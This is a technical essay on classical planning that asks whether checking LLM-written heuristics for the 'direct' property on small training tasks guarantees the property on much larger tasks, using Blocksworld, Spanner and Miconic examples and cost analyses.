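# Whether checks on small training tasks certify learned planning heuristics on much larger tasks

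## Planning tasks, heuristics and the properties worth checking

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a given situation to a desired one. In classical planning, its simplest form, each action has exactly one outcome, the planner always has complete information about the situation, and only the planner's actions change it. Even so, the number of possible situations soon becomes far too large to try one by one. Most planners therefore use a *heuristic*, a function that gives a numerical estimate of each situation's distance from the goal, and explore situations with low estimates first.

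Experts can write a heuristic by hand for one kind of problem, and general-purpose methods can derive one from the problem description. A heuristic can also be learned from small examples. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had a large language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, write heuristics as Python programs. They tested each program on small training problems for a formal property under which even a very crude search cannot get stuck. They then used the programs that passed on problems many times larger, where nobody had tested the property. How much assurance carries over to the larger problems depends on what the property requires.

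### A task in Blocksworld

A *domain* is a family of planning tasks with the same kinds of objects and the same actions. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a robot arm that holds at most one block rearranges blocks into stacks. It has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a held block on the table, stack a held block on another block, and unstack a block from the one below it. The arm can lift a block, or place another on it, only if the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

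A *task* is one problem in the domain, with its own objects, initial state and goal. For example, a task might have four blocks, b1 to b4, with b1 initially on b2 and b3 on b4. The goal is to swap the upper blocks, so that b1 is on b4 and b3 is on b2. A *state* is the complete list of facts that are true at one moment, such as "b1 is on b2" or "the arm is empty". An action is available when its conditions hold, and it changes the list in a fixed way. Unstacking b1 removes both example facts and adds "the arm holds b1" and "b2 is clear", among other changes. A state's *successors* are the states one action away. The initial state here has two, since the arm can lift either b1 or b3.

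A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state satisfying the goal. One plan for the swap has six actions: unstack b1, put it on the table, unstack b3, stack it on b2, pick up b1, stack it on b4. No plan is shorter. The arm must lift and release each upper block at least once, which takes four actions. The first block it lifts cannot go straight to its target, which is still covered, so the arm must put that block down elsewhere and pick it up again, which takes two more.

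This task has 125 states. A Blocksworld task with ten blocks has about 105 million, so a program can examine every state only when the task is very small.

A state is *solvable* if some plan reaches the goal from it, and a *dead end* if none does. In the Spanner domain, a man walks along a one-way corridor, collecting spanners on the way to a gate where he must tighten some loose nuts. Each spanner breaks after tightening one nut. If he walks past spanners he needs, he can't go back for them, and he has reached a dead end. Blocksworld has no dead ends, because the arm can always reverse its last action.

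### Two searches, and where one of them stops

*Hill climbing* keeps only the current state in memory. It repeatedly moves to an *improving successor*, a successor with a strictly lower heuristic value, until it reaches a goal or finds no improving successor. *Greedy best-first search* keeps every state it has generated in an open list and always expands the one with the lowest value, generating that state's successors and adding them to the list. When one route leads to states with higher values, the search can return to an earlier alternative. If it discards no states, it eventually finds a plan whenever one exists, even with a poor heuristic, but it may expand an enormous number of states first.

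Suppose the heuristic counts misplaced blocks, including any block in the arm. Its value at the start of the swap task is 2, and lifting either b1 or b3 leaves it at 2. Hill climbing stops before its first action because it is on a *plateau*, where some successors have an equal value but none has a lower one.

Pereira and colleagues describe a more careful heuristic, written by Gemini for Blocksworld, that can fail in a different way. It adds 2 for each misplaced block, subtracts 1 if the arm holds a block, and adds 2 for each deadlock it detects. In the swap task the initial value is 2 × 2 = 4. Once the arm holds b3, whose target b2 lies under b1, the deadlock penalty applies and the value is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. Lifting b1 instead also gives 5. The two blocks are in each other's way from the start, but the program adds the penalty only when the arm is holding one of them. The initial state is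 therefore a *local minimum*, a state whose successors all have higher values. Hill climbing stops there, but greedy best-first search can expand a state of value 5 and continue along the six-action plan, along which the value then falls to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

A later version of the program also adds the penalty in the initial state. That state now has value 6 and both successors have value 5, so hill climbing can move. The same problem occurs in larger tasks. In one with 22 blocks, another of Gemini's programs gave a state the value 38, and all thirteen available actions led to states of value 39.

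### Descending heuristics and direct heuristics

*Correlation Complexity of Classical Planning Domains* (Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues, 2016) gives two conditions that a heuristic must satisfy for hill climbing never to stop before reaching a goal. Both concern *alive* states, which are states that are reachable from the initial state, solvable and not goals.

- A heuristic is *descending* if every alive state has an improving successor.
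- It is *dead-end avoiding* if every improving successor of an alive state is solvable.

The restriction to alive states excludes dead ends and states that never arise. If every non-goal state needed an improving successor, every state in a finite task would have a path to a goal along which the heuristic values fall, which is impossible for a dead end. States that never arise, such as one with two blocks directly on top of the same third block, don't need to be constrained.

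The Spanner domain illustrates the second condition. *Generalized Potential Heuristics for Classical Planning*, by Francès, Corrêa and colleagues, gives a heuristic for Spanner that meets both conditions. It adds up the number of spanners not yet picked up, the number of loose nuts, the distance to the gate, and twice the number of spanners behind the man. If there is a spanner where he stands, picking it up lowers the sum by 1. Walking on without it shortens the distance by 1 but adds 2 for the spanner left behind, so the sum rises by 1 and hill climbing will not take that step.

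Together the two conditions are stronger than hill climbing needs, because they cover alive states that the search would never enter. Dold and Helmert (2024) proposed a weaker requirement in *Novelty vs. Potential Heuristics*. They compared heuristic values to altitudes and imagined pouring water onto the initial state. The water flows from each state it reaches to all lower neighbours, and drains away at goals. The states it touches are called *wet*. The requirement is only that the water reaches a goal, regardless of the heuristic values elsewhere.

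Pereira and colleagues call a heuristic with this property *direct*. A heuristic is direct for a solvable task if every wet non-goal state has an improving successor and none of those improving successors is a dead end. In a finite task, the second condition follows from the first. A path of improving steps that entered a dead end could never reach a goal, so it would have to stop at a wet state with no improving successor, which the first condition rules out.

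A graph with five states, adapted from an example by Pereira and colleagues, shows that the two properties differ. Its initial state is s₀ and its goal is g.

| State | Successors | Value | Improving successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a, b | 3 | b |
| a | s₀ | 3 | none |
| b | d | 2 | d |
| d | g | 1 | g |
| g | none | 0 | not required |

State a is alive because one action leads to it from s₀ and a path runs from it back through s₀ to the goal. It has no improving successor, because s₀ also has value 3, so the heuristic is not descending. The heuristic is still direct, because the only falling path from s₀ goes through b and d to g and does not reach a.

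Whether the heuristic is descending and direct depends on the value of a. If the value is 4, moving from a back to s₀ is an improvement, and the heuristic is both descending and direct. If the value is 2, a is as attractive from s₀ as b, so hill climbing may move to a and get stuck there. The heuristic is then neither descending nor direct, although a hill climber that chose b would still reach the goal. A single successful run therefore does not establish that a heuristic is direct, because the property covers every choice among improving successors.

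A direct heuristic is enough for hill climbing to reach a goal. Hill climbing starts in s₀ and makes only improving moves, so every state it visits is wet. If the current state is not a goal, it has an improving successor because the heuristic is direct. Each move strictly lowers the heuristic value, so no state can occur twice. Since the task has finitely many states, the search must end, and it can end only at a goal.

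Seipp and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for descending, dead-end avoiding heuristics. They also showed that if all values are whole numbers, hill climbing needs at most as many steps as the difference between the initial value and the smallest value of any state. That difference can be very large. They mention tasks that imitate a binary counter, where a very simple heuristic has both properties but every plan has exponentially many steps. A search with a direct heuristic can't get stuck, but it may need more than five minutes to find a plan, so running out of time is no evidence against the property.

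Every solvable task has a direct heuristic. The exact number of remaining actions is an example, because it falls by one with each step of a shortest plan. But computing that number amounts to solving the task. A heuristic is worth learning only if the same program is direct on many tasks in the domain.

### Admissible and consistent heuristics

Hill climbing with a direct heuristic finds a plan, but not necessarily a lowest-cost one. Guaranteeing the lowest cost requires a different kind of property. A heuristic *h* is *admissible* if it never overestimates, meaning that *h*(s) ≤ *h\**(s) for every state s, where *h\**(s) is the cost of a lowest-cost plan from s, or infinity if s is a dead end. The search algorithm A\* always expands the state with the lowest sum of its heuristic value and the cost of the best known path to it. With an admissible heuristic, A\* returns a lowest-cost plan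 whenever a plan exists.

Admissibility is hard to prove directly because *h\**(s) depends on all the plans that start in s. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) instead use two local conditions in *LeanPlan*, a planning system that pairs heuristics written by a language model with machine-checked proofs. The heuristic must be *goal-aware*, with value 0 in every goal state, and *consistent*, meaning that *h*(s) ≤ *c* + *h*(s′) whenever an action of cost *c* leads from s to s′. Consistency ensures that no action lowers the value by more than the action costs. Along any plan from s to a goal, the value therefore falls by at most the plan's total cost. Since it ends at 0, it must start no higher than that cost. This holds for every plan from s, including the cheapest, so the heuristic is admissible.

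Their heuristic for Miconic, a domain in which a lift carries passengers between floors, adds 2 for each passenger still waiting (who must board and later leave), 1 for each passenger in the lift, and 1 for each floor other than the current one where somebody still has to board or leave. Suppose the lift is at floor 0, Ann waits at floor 1 to go to floor 2, and Ben waits at floor 2 to go to floor 1. The heuristic gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan has seven actions, since the lift must visit one of the two floors twice. The estimate is therefore one too low, which admissibility allows.

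The same example shows that an admissible heuristic need not be direct. The lift can go to floor 1, which lowers the value to 5, and Ann can board, which lowers it to 4. Going to floor 2 next leaves the value at 4, because floor 2 drops out of the count but floor 1 enters it as Ben's destination. No other action lowers the value either. The same happens if the lift goes to Ben's floor first, so hill climbing always gets stuck on this task, even though Pereira and colleagues proved the heuristic both consistent and admissible.

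Conversely, doubling every value of a direct heuristic leaves it direct, because the order of the values does not change, but the doubled values will generally be overestimates. A test or proof of one property therefore does not establish the other.

### From every task in the sample to every task in the domain

A domain usually contains infinitely many tasks because a task may have any number of objects. One heuristic can still apply unchanged to all of them, even as their state spaces grow, if it uses quantities that make sense at any size, such as the number of misplaced blocks or the number of spanners behind the man.

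This leads to two claims that are easy to run together. For the direct property they are:

1. In every task of the training sample, every wet state that is not a goal has an improving successor.
2. In every solvable task of the domain, every wet state that is not a goal has an improving successor.

The training check, which follows improving moves through each small task in search of a stuck state, tests the first claim. Anyone who applies the heuristic to a new, larger task relies on the second claim, at least for that task. The two claims differ only in the range of tasks they cover. One stuck state in one task is a *counterexample* and refutes the second claim, but finding none in a finite sample does not prove it unless some further argument links the small tasks to the large ones. Pereira and colleagues list among their method's limitations that passing the check does not certify that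 a heuristic is direct on unseen tasks. To *certify* here means to guarantee by a valid argument that a property holds on every task of a stated class. Admissibility has the same two readings, with "the heuristic never overestimates" in place of the condition on wet states.

Most of the evidence on how far learned heuristics generalise comes from one benchmark, the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each entrant's system learned from training tasks in a domain and then solved unseen tasks from the same domain. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier editions usually had training and evaluation tasks of similar difficulty. In 2023 the organisers provided only easy training tasks, 89 to 99 for each of the ten domains. They evaluated on 90 tasks per domain, 900 in all, split equally between easy, medium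 and hard. The size ranges below come from *IPC 2023*, by the track's organisers, Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023).

| Domain | What the tasks involve | Size measured by | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearranging stacks of blocks | blocks | 5–30 | 35–150 | 160–500 |
| Childsnack | making and serving sandwiches, some gluten-free | children | 4–10 | 15–40 | 50–300 |
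| Ferry | moving cars on a ferry that holds one | cars | 1–20 | 10–100 | 200–1000 |
| Floortile | painting a grid without stepping on wet paint | tiles per side | 3–8 | 10–22 | 25–37 |
| Miconic | carrying passengers in a lift | passengers | 1–10 | 20–80 | 50–500 |
| Rovers | sampling, taking images and sending back data | rovers | 1–4 | 5–10 | 15–30 |
| Satellite | calibrating instruments and taking images | satellites | 3–10 | 15–40 | 50–100 |
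| Sokoban | pushing boxes to target squares | boxes | 1–4 | 5–35 | 40–80 |
| Spanner | collecting spanners along a one-way path | spanners | 1–10 | 30–90 | 100–500 |
| Transport | delivering packages by truck | trucks | 3–6 | 10–20 | 30–50 |

About ten of the training tasks in each domain are handwritten base cases, small enough for a program to generate every state. The rest are also easy. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira and colleagues count objects of all types together and find that the hard test tasks have 2.5 to 57 times as many as the largest training task in their domain. Of the 900 test tasks, 595 have more objects than any training task in the same domain.

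The domains also differ in inherent difficulty. Simple strategies solve every Spanner task in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the task's size. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and no polynomial-time method is known for any PSPACE-complete problem.

Training and testing tasks can differ in more than size. In Transport, each truck holds two packages in the easy tasks, four in the medium ones and ten in the hard ones. A heuristic whose arithmetic works only for trucks that hold two packages could pass on every easy task and first fail when a truck has room for a third.

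## How the training check works and what a pass proves

The direct property covers every choice among improving successors, so Pereira and colleagues' training check has to follow every sequence of improving moves. It uses depth-first search, which follows one path to its end and then backs up to the last point with an untried move.

### The search for a stuck state

The search keeps a stack of states that it has yet to examine. At the start the stack holds only the task's initial state. The search then repeats four steps:

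1. Take the top state off the stack. If it is a goal, drop it and take the next one.
2. Generate all successors of the state and compute their heuristic values.
3. If no successor has a lower value than the state itself, stop, and return the state, its value, and all its successors with their values.
4. Otherwise, put the improving successors on the stack, and no others.

The task passes when the stack is empty. The search never puts successors with equal or higher values on the stack, so it examines only wet states. In the five-state graph of the previous section, it would examine s₀, b, d and g but not a.

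The check goes through the training tasks in order and stops at the first failure. In Blocksworld, there are 99 tasks of increasing difficulty. A failure proves that hill climbing can get stuck on that task, because a path of improving moves leads from the initial state to the stuck state.

### From a counterexample to a new program

The check is one half of *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, an established method for writing programs automatically. A synthesizer proposes a program, and a verifier compares it with a formal specification. If the program is wrong, the verifier returns an input on which it fails. The synthesizer uses that input to repair or discard the program, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no fault. Suppose the program must return the larger of two numbers, and the first proposal always returns the first number. The verifier might return the pair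 (1, 2), for which the answer should be 2. That pair also rules out every other program that returns 1 for it.

In a textbook loop between a synthesizer and a verifier, the verifier covers every input the specification allows, so a program that passes is correct. In Pereira and colleagues' repair loop, Gemini is the synthesizer and the depth-first search is the verifier, but the search covers only the training tasks. The loop can therefore end with a program that is still wrong on some other task.

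Most earlier work with language models gave the model only a score, or used scores to choose among finished programs. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked a model for a heuristic 25 separate times per domain and kept the one with which greedy best-first search solved the most training tasks. Pereira and colleagues call this method sample-and-select. A score of 60 tasks out of 99 shows that a program is imperfect, but not which state it gets wrong.

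The repair loop starts from the same prompt as sample-and-select, which contains the domain description, the smallest and largest training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains, some of the planner's code and a checklist. Directness is first mentioned after a program fails on a training task, in a repair prompt that defines it and asks for a heuristic that is direct on that task as well. The repair prompt includes the failed task, the stuck state with its successors and their values, and every earlier program with the reason it failed. Each new program must pass the whole training set, so a repair that breaks an earlier task is rejected. The training tasks are therefore used both to develop the program and to decide whether to accept it, which matters for any statistical claim about the result.

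The swap task from the previous section shows what a repair involves. The first heuristic gives the initial state the value 4 and both of its successors the value 5, so the check stops after examining one state. The fault is that the program tests for a deadlock differently depending on whether the arm is empty. When the arm is empty, the program adds the penalty only if a block's target is misplaced. Here the targets, b2 and b4, are both correctly placed. When the arm holds a block, the program also adds the penalty if something covers the target, as one of the upper blocks does here.

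Simply deleting the penalty would only move the local minimum one step further on, and the check would find it in the second state it examined. Lifting a block would then lower the value from 4 to 3, but putting it down anywhere would raise the value back to 4. For example, if the arm holds b1, it can place b1 on the table, back on b2 or on b3, and each choice leaves two misplaced blocks and an empty arm.

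Gemini's final program instead builds a graph of which misplaced blocks are in each other's way. Because b3 covers b1's target and b1 covers b3's, the graph contains a cycle, and the program adds the penalty while the arm is still empty. The table compares the three versions along the six-action plan.

| State | First heuristic | Penalty deleted | Repaired heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial state | 4 | 4 | 6 |
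| arm holds b1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| b1 on the table | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| arm holds b3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b3 on b2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| arm holds b1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b1 on b4, goal reached | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repaired values along this plan equal the number of actions remaining. One of the two blocks has to be put down somewhere other than its target, and the repair works because the initial value now includes the two extra actions this requires.

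Pereira and colleagues describe a similar repair in Satellite. The first heuristic for that domain estimates each missing image separately and ignores the order of the actions. In a simplified case, a satellite already points at the object it should photograph, and its instrument is on but not calibrated. The first heuristic gives 2, counting one action to calibrate and one to take the image. But the satellite must turn to a calibration target before it can calibrate, and after that turn the estimate rises to 3 because the heuristic now also counts turning back. The final heuristic counts the remaining actions as a sequence: turn, calibrate, turn back, take the image. It gives 4 before the first turn and 3 after it.

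Repairs do not always succeed on the first attempt. Pereira and colleagues reproduce a prompt that records four successive failures in Blocksworld. The first program passed five tasks and failed on the sixth, which has only three blocks. With b3 in the arm the value was 3, but putting b3 on the table gave 4 and stacking it on b2 gave 6. This is the same kind of fault as the one in the column with the deleted penalty. The second program passed 16 tasks before it reached a state of value 10 from which all three available actions led to 11. The third passed 17 and stopped at a state of value 8 whose three successors had value 9. The fourth passed 73 tasks before failing.

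The number of programs per run varied widely between domains. Each domain had three runs, so the individual counts can be worked out from the published minimum, maximum and total. In seven of the 30 runs, the first program passed every training task, although the prompt had not mentioned the property. Two of those runs were in Blocksworld and two in Spanner. Two of the three Sokoban runs needed eleven programs, the first attempt plus all ten permitted repairs.

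### What a completed search proves

Suppose the search on a task ends with an empty stack and no failure. The heuristic is then direct for that task.

The argument starts from the fact that the search has examined every wet state. The initial state starts on the stack, and whenever the search examines a non-goal state, it adds all of that state's improving successors. A chain of improving moves leads from the initial state to every wet state, so examining each state in the chain adds the next one to the stack. Every non-goal wet state also has an improving successor, because otherwise the search would have stopped there.

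The procedure rules out dead ends without testing whether a state is solvable, which would be as hard as planning from that state. As the previous section showed, a falling path that enters a dead end must stop at a non-goal state without an improving successor. The search reports any such state as a failure, so if it completes without a failure, no falling path enters a dead end.

This argument assumes that the program always returns the same value for the same state. A Python program could violate that assumption by storing information between calls, and hill climbing might then use values that differ from those in the check.

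The check may detect a dead end only after the search has entered it. In a small Spanner task, for example, there are two spanners and two loose nuts, and the man starts at the first spanner, two steps from the gate. The second spanner is one step ahead of him. If the heuristic adds the distance to the gate and the number of loose nuts, its initial value is 2 + 2 = 4. Picking up the first spanner leaves the value at 4, but walking on without it lowers the value to 3. That move is the mistake, because the man needs both spanners and cannot come back. Walking on again lowers the value to 2 and brings him to the gate with no spanner and no available action. The search reports a failure only at that point.

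When a stuck state has no available actions, the feedback has no successors to list, so it gives the value of the state before it. Pereira and colleagues add the suggestion that the stuck state should have at least that value, so that hill climbing does not enter it. In the example, this would raise the value of the state at the gate from 2 to at least 3. If nothing else in the program changed, it would fail again one step earlier, at the second spanner, where neither walking on nor picking up the spanner would bring the value below 3. A lasting repair has to discourage plans that leave the first spanner behind. The Spanner heuristic of Francès and colleagues does this by adding 2 for every spanner behind the man.

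### Why one task can already be hard

Finding a direct heuristic for a single task is as hard as solving the task. Hill climbing with a direct heuristic reaches a goal, which gives a plan. Conversely, a plan can be turned into a direct heuristic. If the plan has *n* actions and visits no state twice, its states get the values *n*, *n* − 1, and so on down to 0 at the goal, and every state outside the plan gets *n* + 1. Every falling path from the initial state then stays on the plan, and each state on the plan before the goal has an improving successor.

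A direct heuristic therefore exists exactly when the task is solvable. Deciding whether a task is solvable is EXPSPACE-hard when the task is written in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning domains and tasks. That is, it is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with memory that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

The construction from a plan also shows that a program can pass the check without being useful on other tasks. A program could store one plan for each training task and assign values as above. It would pass a complete check on all 99 training tasks and be useless on a new one. The Blocksworld and Satellite programs that Pereira and colleagues describe compute their values from relations between objects. But that is evident from how the programs work, and a pass alone could not distinguish them from programs that store plans.

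Checking an existing heuristic can also be hard. Pereira and colleagues cite a proof by Helmert and others about *potential heuristics*, which add up fixed weights for features of a state. The proof shows that checking whether such a heuristic is descending and dead-end avoiding is PSPACE-complete for tasks written in propositional logic. Being descending and dead-end avoiding is the stronger of the two properties, but the search used to check the direct property can also become very large, even when the heuristic is good and the task is easy.

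Suppose a Blocksworld task has 14 towers of two blocks each, and the goal is to have every block on the table. The heuristic adds 2 for each misplaced block and subtracts 1 while the arm holds a block. The heuristic is direct on this task because lifting an upper block lowers the value by 1, putting that block on the table lowers it by 1 again, and no other action lowers it. Hill climbing reaches the goal in 28 moves, but the arm can take the towers down in any of about 87 billion orders.

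A search that remembers the states it has examined does not need to follow each order separately. It still has to examine 131,072 states, of which 2¹⁴ = 16,384 have the arm empty and 14 × 2¹³ = 114,688 have it holding a block. Each additional tower slightly more than doubles the total. The states have about 21 successors on average, so the search computes roughly 2.8 million heuristic values. The task has 28 blocks, one fewer than the largest Blocksworld training task.

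### When the time runs out

Pereira and colleagues limit the check to 30 seconds and 8 GiB of memory per task. To finish the task with 14 towers in that time, the search would have to compute about 94,000 heuristic values per second. If the 30 seconds run out before the search finds a counterexample, the check treats the heuristic as direct on that task and moves on to the next.

Counting a timeout as a pass avoids rejecting a good heuristic merely because it allows many different plans. If passing required a completed search, the task with 14 towers could count against a heuristic that solves it without a wasted move. But this means a pass can mean two things. If the search finished, the heuristic is direct on the task. If the search timed out, it found no stuck state among those it had time to examine, and it may not have reached a goal, because a falling path can be very long.

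An interrupted depth-first search leaves out states systematically, because it explores everything that can follow its first move before it tries the alternatives. In the tower task, suppose it begins by lifting a block called A. Even if it remembers every state, it examines 61,441 further states before it tries another first move, and in all of them A is either in the arm or already on the table. If the heuristic had a fault that appeared only when another tower came down before A's, a check that stopped before then would miss it. Hill climbing could later choose another tower first and encounter the fault.

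Pereira and colleagues state that their loop always found a heuristic that is "direct on every training task", and their diagram of the method labels the result a verified direct heuristic. But by their own rule, the check has established this only for the training tasks on which the search finished. The 18 May 2026 version of the paper does not report how many tasks ran out of time. Pereira and colleagues submitted their experimental data as supplementary material and said they would release it publicly once the paper was accepted.

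### What the loop costs

The repair loop needed 101 programs over its 30 runs, an average of 3.4 per run. Sokoban runs averaged nine programs and Floortile runs about eight, while no run in the other eight domains needed more than five. Sample-and-select always requests 25 programs per domain, about 7.4 times as many as the average run of the loop.

The reported difference in evaluation time is much larger. The loop took an average of 10.75 minutes per domain to check the programs, while sample-and-select took 206.25 hours of processor time, about 1,150 times as long. Much of the saving is real, because the loop rejects a faulty program at its first counterexample, whereas sample-and-select runs every program on the training tasks.

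However, the 206.25 hours and the 10.75 minutes do not seem to measure the same thing. Corrêa and colleagues evaluated 25 programs on 99 training tasks with a limit of five minutes per task. If every run had used its full five minutes, the total would have been exactly 206.25 hours (25 × 99 × 5 minutes). That figure therefore looks like an upper limit, while the 10.75 minutes is an average of actual running times. Many of the training tasks are tiny, and a planner with a reasonable heuristic solves them in well under five minutes, so the true ratio is probably well below 1,150.

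Comparing upper limits on both sides gives a more cautious estimate. At 3.4 programs per run, 99 tasks and 30 seconds per task, the repair loop could take at most about 2.8 hours in an average run. That is still about 74 times less than 206.25 hours. Writing fewer programs accounts for a factor of 7.4, and the shorter time limit for a factor of 10. The shorter limit also leaves some searches unfinished, so saving time this way may make the check prove less.

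The evaluation time also gives a rough upper limit on how many searches timed out. It averaged 10.75 minutes per domain, or 6,450 seconds over the ten domains, which is enough for at most 215 timeouts of 30 seconds each. Each domain has between 89 and 99 training tasks, so there are at least 890 in total. If the 10.75 minutes includes all the processor time spent on checks, then on average at least three quarters of the final passes came from completed searches. The estimate fails if the 10.75 minutes is elapsed time and several tasks were checked in parallel.

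Even if it holds, the timeouts need not be spread evenly. A domain with 99 training tasks would use 49.5 minutes if every search timed out, so the total would allow this in two whole domains. Timeouts are also more likely on the larger training tasks, which usually have more falling paths to follow. These tasks are the most similar to those the heuristic will later run on.

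## Why a property can hold on small tasks and fail on larger ones

The fourth Blocksworld program in the repair prompt that Pereira and colleagues reproduce passed the first 73 tasks but got stuck on task 74, which has 22 blocks. The three earlier programs had failed on tasks 6, 17 and 18, which have at most five blocks. In the state where the fourth program got stuck, the arm is empty and the blocks stand in 13 piles: one of five blocks, one of four, two of two, and nine single blocks. Lifting the top block of any pile raises the heuristic value from 38 to 39.

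If the training set had ended at task 73, the loop would have accepted the fourth program, and the actual end at task 99 is just as arbitrary. The only Blocksworld run that needed repairs ended with its fifth program. If the prompt comes from that run, the fifth program passed all 99 tasks. Pereira and colleagues report that the largest of those tasks has 29 blocks, while the largest test task has 488.

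The third program passed task 17 and failed on task 18, although both have five blocks, so size alone does not explain the trace, and the arrangement of the blocks must have made the difference. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, which gives 251,001 pairs of a starting arrangement and a complete goal. Treating tasks that differ only in the names of the blocks as the same still leaves more than 2,000, while the training set has 99 tasks across all sizes.

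A counterexample can therefore be missing from the training set either because the sample left out a small task that contains it or because no small task contains it. Adding more small tasks helps only in the first case. The published prompt omits both the goal of task 74 and the fourth program's code, so it is unclear which case applies to that program.

### What only larger tasks contain

Some faults appear only when a task has enough objects. In the swap task from the earlier sections, b1 and b3 are in each other's way. A repaired heuristic that adds its deadlock penalty of 2 only once, however many deadlocks there are, works on this single swap, as the previous section showed.

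A task with eight blocks can contain two separate swaps. Four blocks are misplaced, so the initial value is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. Lifting b1 lowers it to 9. Putting b1 on the table resolves the first deadlock, but the second still triggers the penalty, so the value rises back to 10. Placing b1 anywhere else also gives 10, so hill climbing is stuck. No task with fewer than eight blocks can contain this arrangement.

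A fault that depends on a longer cycle appears only in larger tasks. Consider a circle of two-block towers in which each upper block belongs on the lower block of the next tower. With 15 towers, the circle has 30 blocks, one more than the largest training task. Suppose a program recognises deadlocks of up to 14 blocks and is faultless except on longer circles. It gives the initial state the value 30, because it counts 15 misplaced blocks and detects no deadlock. Lifting any upper block raises the value to 31, because the program subtracts 1 for the held block and adds 2 for its covered target. No selection of tasks with up to 29 blocks could reveal the fault. The same arithmetic would explain the rise from 38 to 39 in task 74, but so would other formulas.

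A fixed number in a program can also make a property hold on small tasks and fail on larger ones. Corrêa and colleagues print a heuristic that DeepSeek R1, another language model, wrote for Spanner. It estimates a cost for each loose nut and adds 1,000,000 for each nut without an available spanner. This penalty is meant to discourage the man from walking past a spanner he needs. In the largest test tasks, with about 250 nuts and 100 locations, the other costs total roughly 26,000, so the penalty is large enough. It would become too small only with about a million nuts.

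A penalty of 100 would also have been enough for every easy task, since these have at most five nuts and ten locations. With 250 nuts and 100 locations, however, one step past a needed spanner would bring the man closer to all the other nuts at once, lowering the estimate by about 250, which is more than the penalty. A training check on easy tasks would give the same result for both constants.

Larger tasks can also bring new values of parameters other than the number of objects, such as truck capacity in Transport, which can be two, four or ten packages. In Satellite, Seipp and Segovia-Aguas list one to three imaging modes for the easy tasks and five to ten for the hard ones. With three modes, a satellite never needs more than three different instruments for its images, so the easy tasks may not reveal that a program puts the fourth instrument in the wrong place in its sequence.

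Other regularities have nothing to do with size. DeepSeek R1's Spanner program finds the man by looking for the name "bob" because, according to its comments, he has that name in the example tasks. If he had another name, the program would return infinity for every state. Corrêa and colleagues found in early trials that a prompt with only one example task sometimes led the model to infer wrong patterns about object names and the format of the goal, so they gave it two. But even 99 examples do not expose an assumption that they all satisfy.

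### Longer paths

Larger tasks usually need longer plans, so hill climbing has more chances to reach a state with no improving successor. Suppose each state on its path has the same small chance *p* of being such a state, independently of the others. The chance of at least one among *n* states is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1 in 10,000, a path of 50 steps would fail about 0.5% of the time and a path of 5,000 steps about 39%. Corrêa and colleagues report several plans of up to 1,500 steps with DeepSeek R1's heuristics, and a path of 1,500 steps would fail about 14% of the time.

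The independence assumption is unrealistic. Neighbouring states differ in only a few facts, so a program that handles one correctly will usually handle the next one too. Failures therefore cluster in some tasks and are absent from others, so fewer tasks contain a failure than independence would predict for the same average rate per state. If a program is direct on the whole domain, *p* is zero and path length makes no difference.

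The training check also examines far more states than one path contains, such as the 131,072 states of the task with 14 towers in the previous section. If those states are independent draws, a fault with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would almost certainly appear among them. The smallest tasks are much less likely to reveal it. The third Blocksworld program solved its 17 tasks with an average of 7.8 expanded states, about 133 in total, and the same fault would appear among 133 draws only 1.3% of the time. Under this model, most of the check's power to detect faults comes from the larger training tasks, where the search is also most likely to run out of time.

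On longer paths, the consequence of a mistake can also appear much later. In Spanner, the effect of leaving a spanner behind may appear only at the gate, and the corridor has 4 to 10 locations in the easy tasks and 50 to 100 in the hard ones. A program that looks a fixed number of steps ahead could therefore avoid this mistake in every short corridor but make it in a long one.

*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), an analysis of standard planning domains, shows that such traps can have any depth. It studies a heuristic that is computed as if actions never made a fact false. In six domains, it is easy to construct arbitrarily long paths through dead ends that this heuristic does not recognise. One of the six is Miconic-ADL, which is not the version of Miconic used in the 2023 competition.

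### Why small tasks may be enough

These examples show that failures on larger tasks are possible, but there is good reason to expect many heuristics to generalise. The direct property concerns one state and its successors at a time, and an action changes only a few facts. If the resulting change in the heuristic's value depends only on the objects near those facts, the size of the rest of the task does not matter. Small tasks may then contain every kind of neighbourhood that occurs in large ones.

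Miconic shows this argument at its strongest. Consider a heuristic that adds 4 for each passenger still waiting and 2 for each passenger in the lift, and subtracts 1 if somebody can board or leave at the current floor. Here "leave" means getting out at the passenger's destination. Every state that is not a goal falls under one of three cases:

- Somebody can board. Boarding replaces a 4 with a 2. Even if nobody else needs the floor and the subtraction of 1 disappears, the value falls by at least 1.
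- Somebody can leave. This removes a 2, so the value again falls by at least 1.
- Nobody can do either. Some passenger still needs another floor, and the lift can go there directly, which lowers the value by 1.

Every non-goal state therefore has an improving successor, and since Miconic has no dead ends, the heuristic is direct. The argument does not depend on the number of passengers or floors. Tasks with two passengers and three floors already contain all three cases, both with and without another passenger who needs the current floor, so even the largest test task, with 485 passengers, adds no new case.

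This argument has a formal version for graph neural networks, which compute a value for each node of a graph by combining it with its neighbours' values over several rounds. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *d-pattern* for what a network can detect around a node after *d* rounds. If all nodes start with the same value, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours, and its 2-pattern also includes how many neighbours each of those has. A network with *d* rounds gives the same output for any two nodes with the same *d*-pattern. If every *d*-pattern in a large graph also occurs in small graphs, the network therefore gives each node of the large graph the same output as some node in a small graph.

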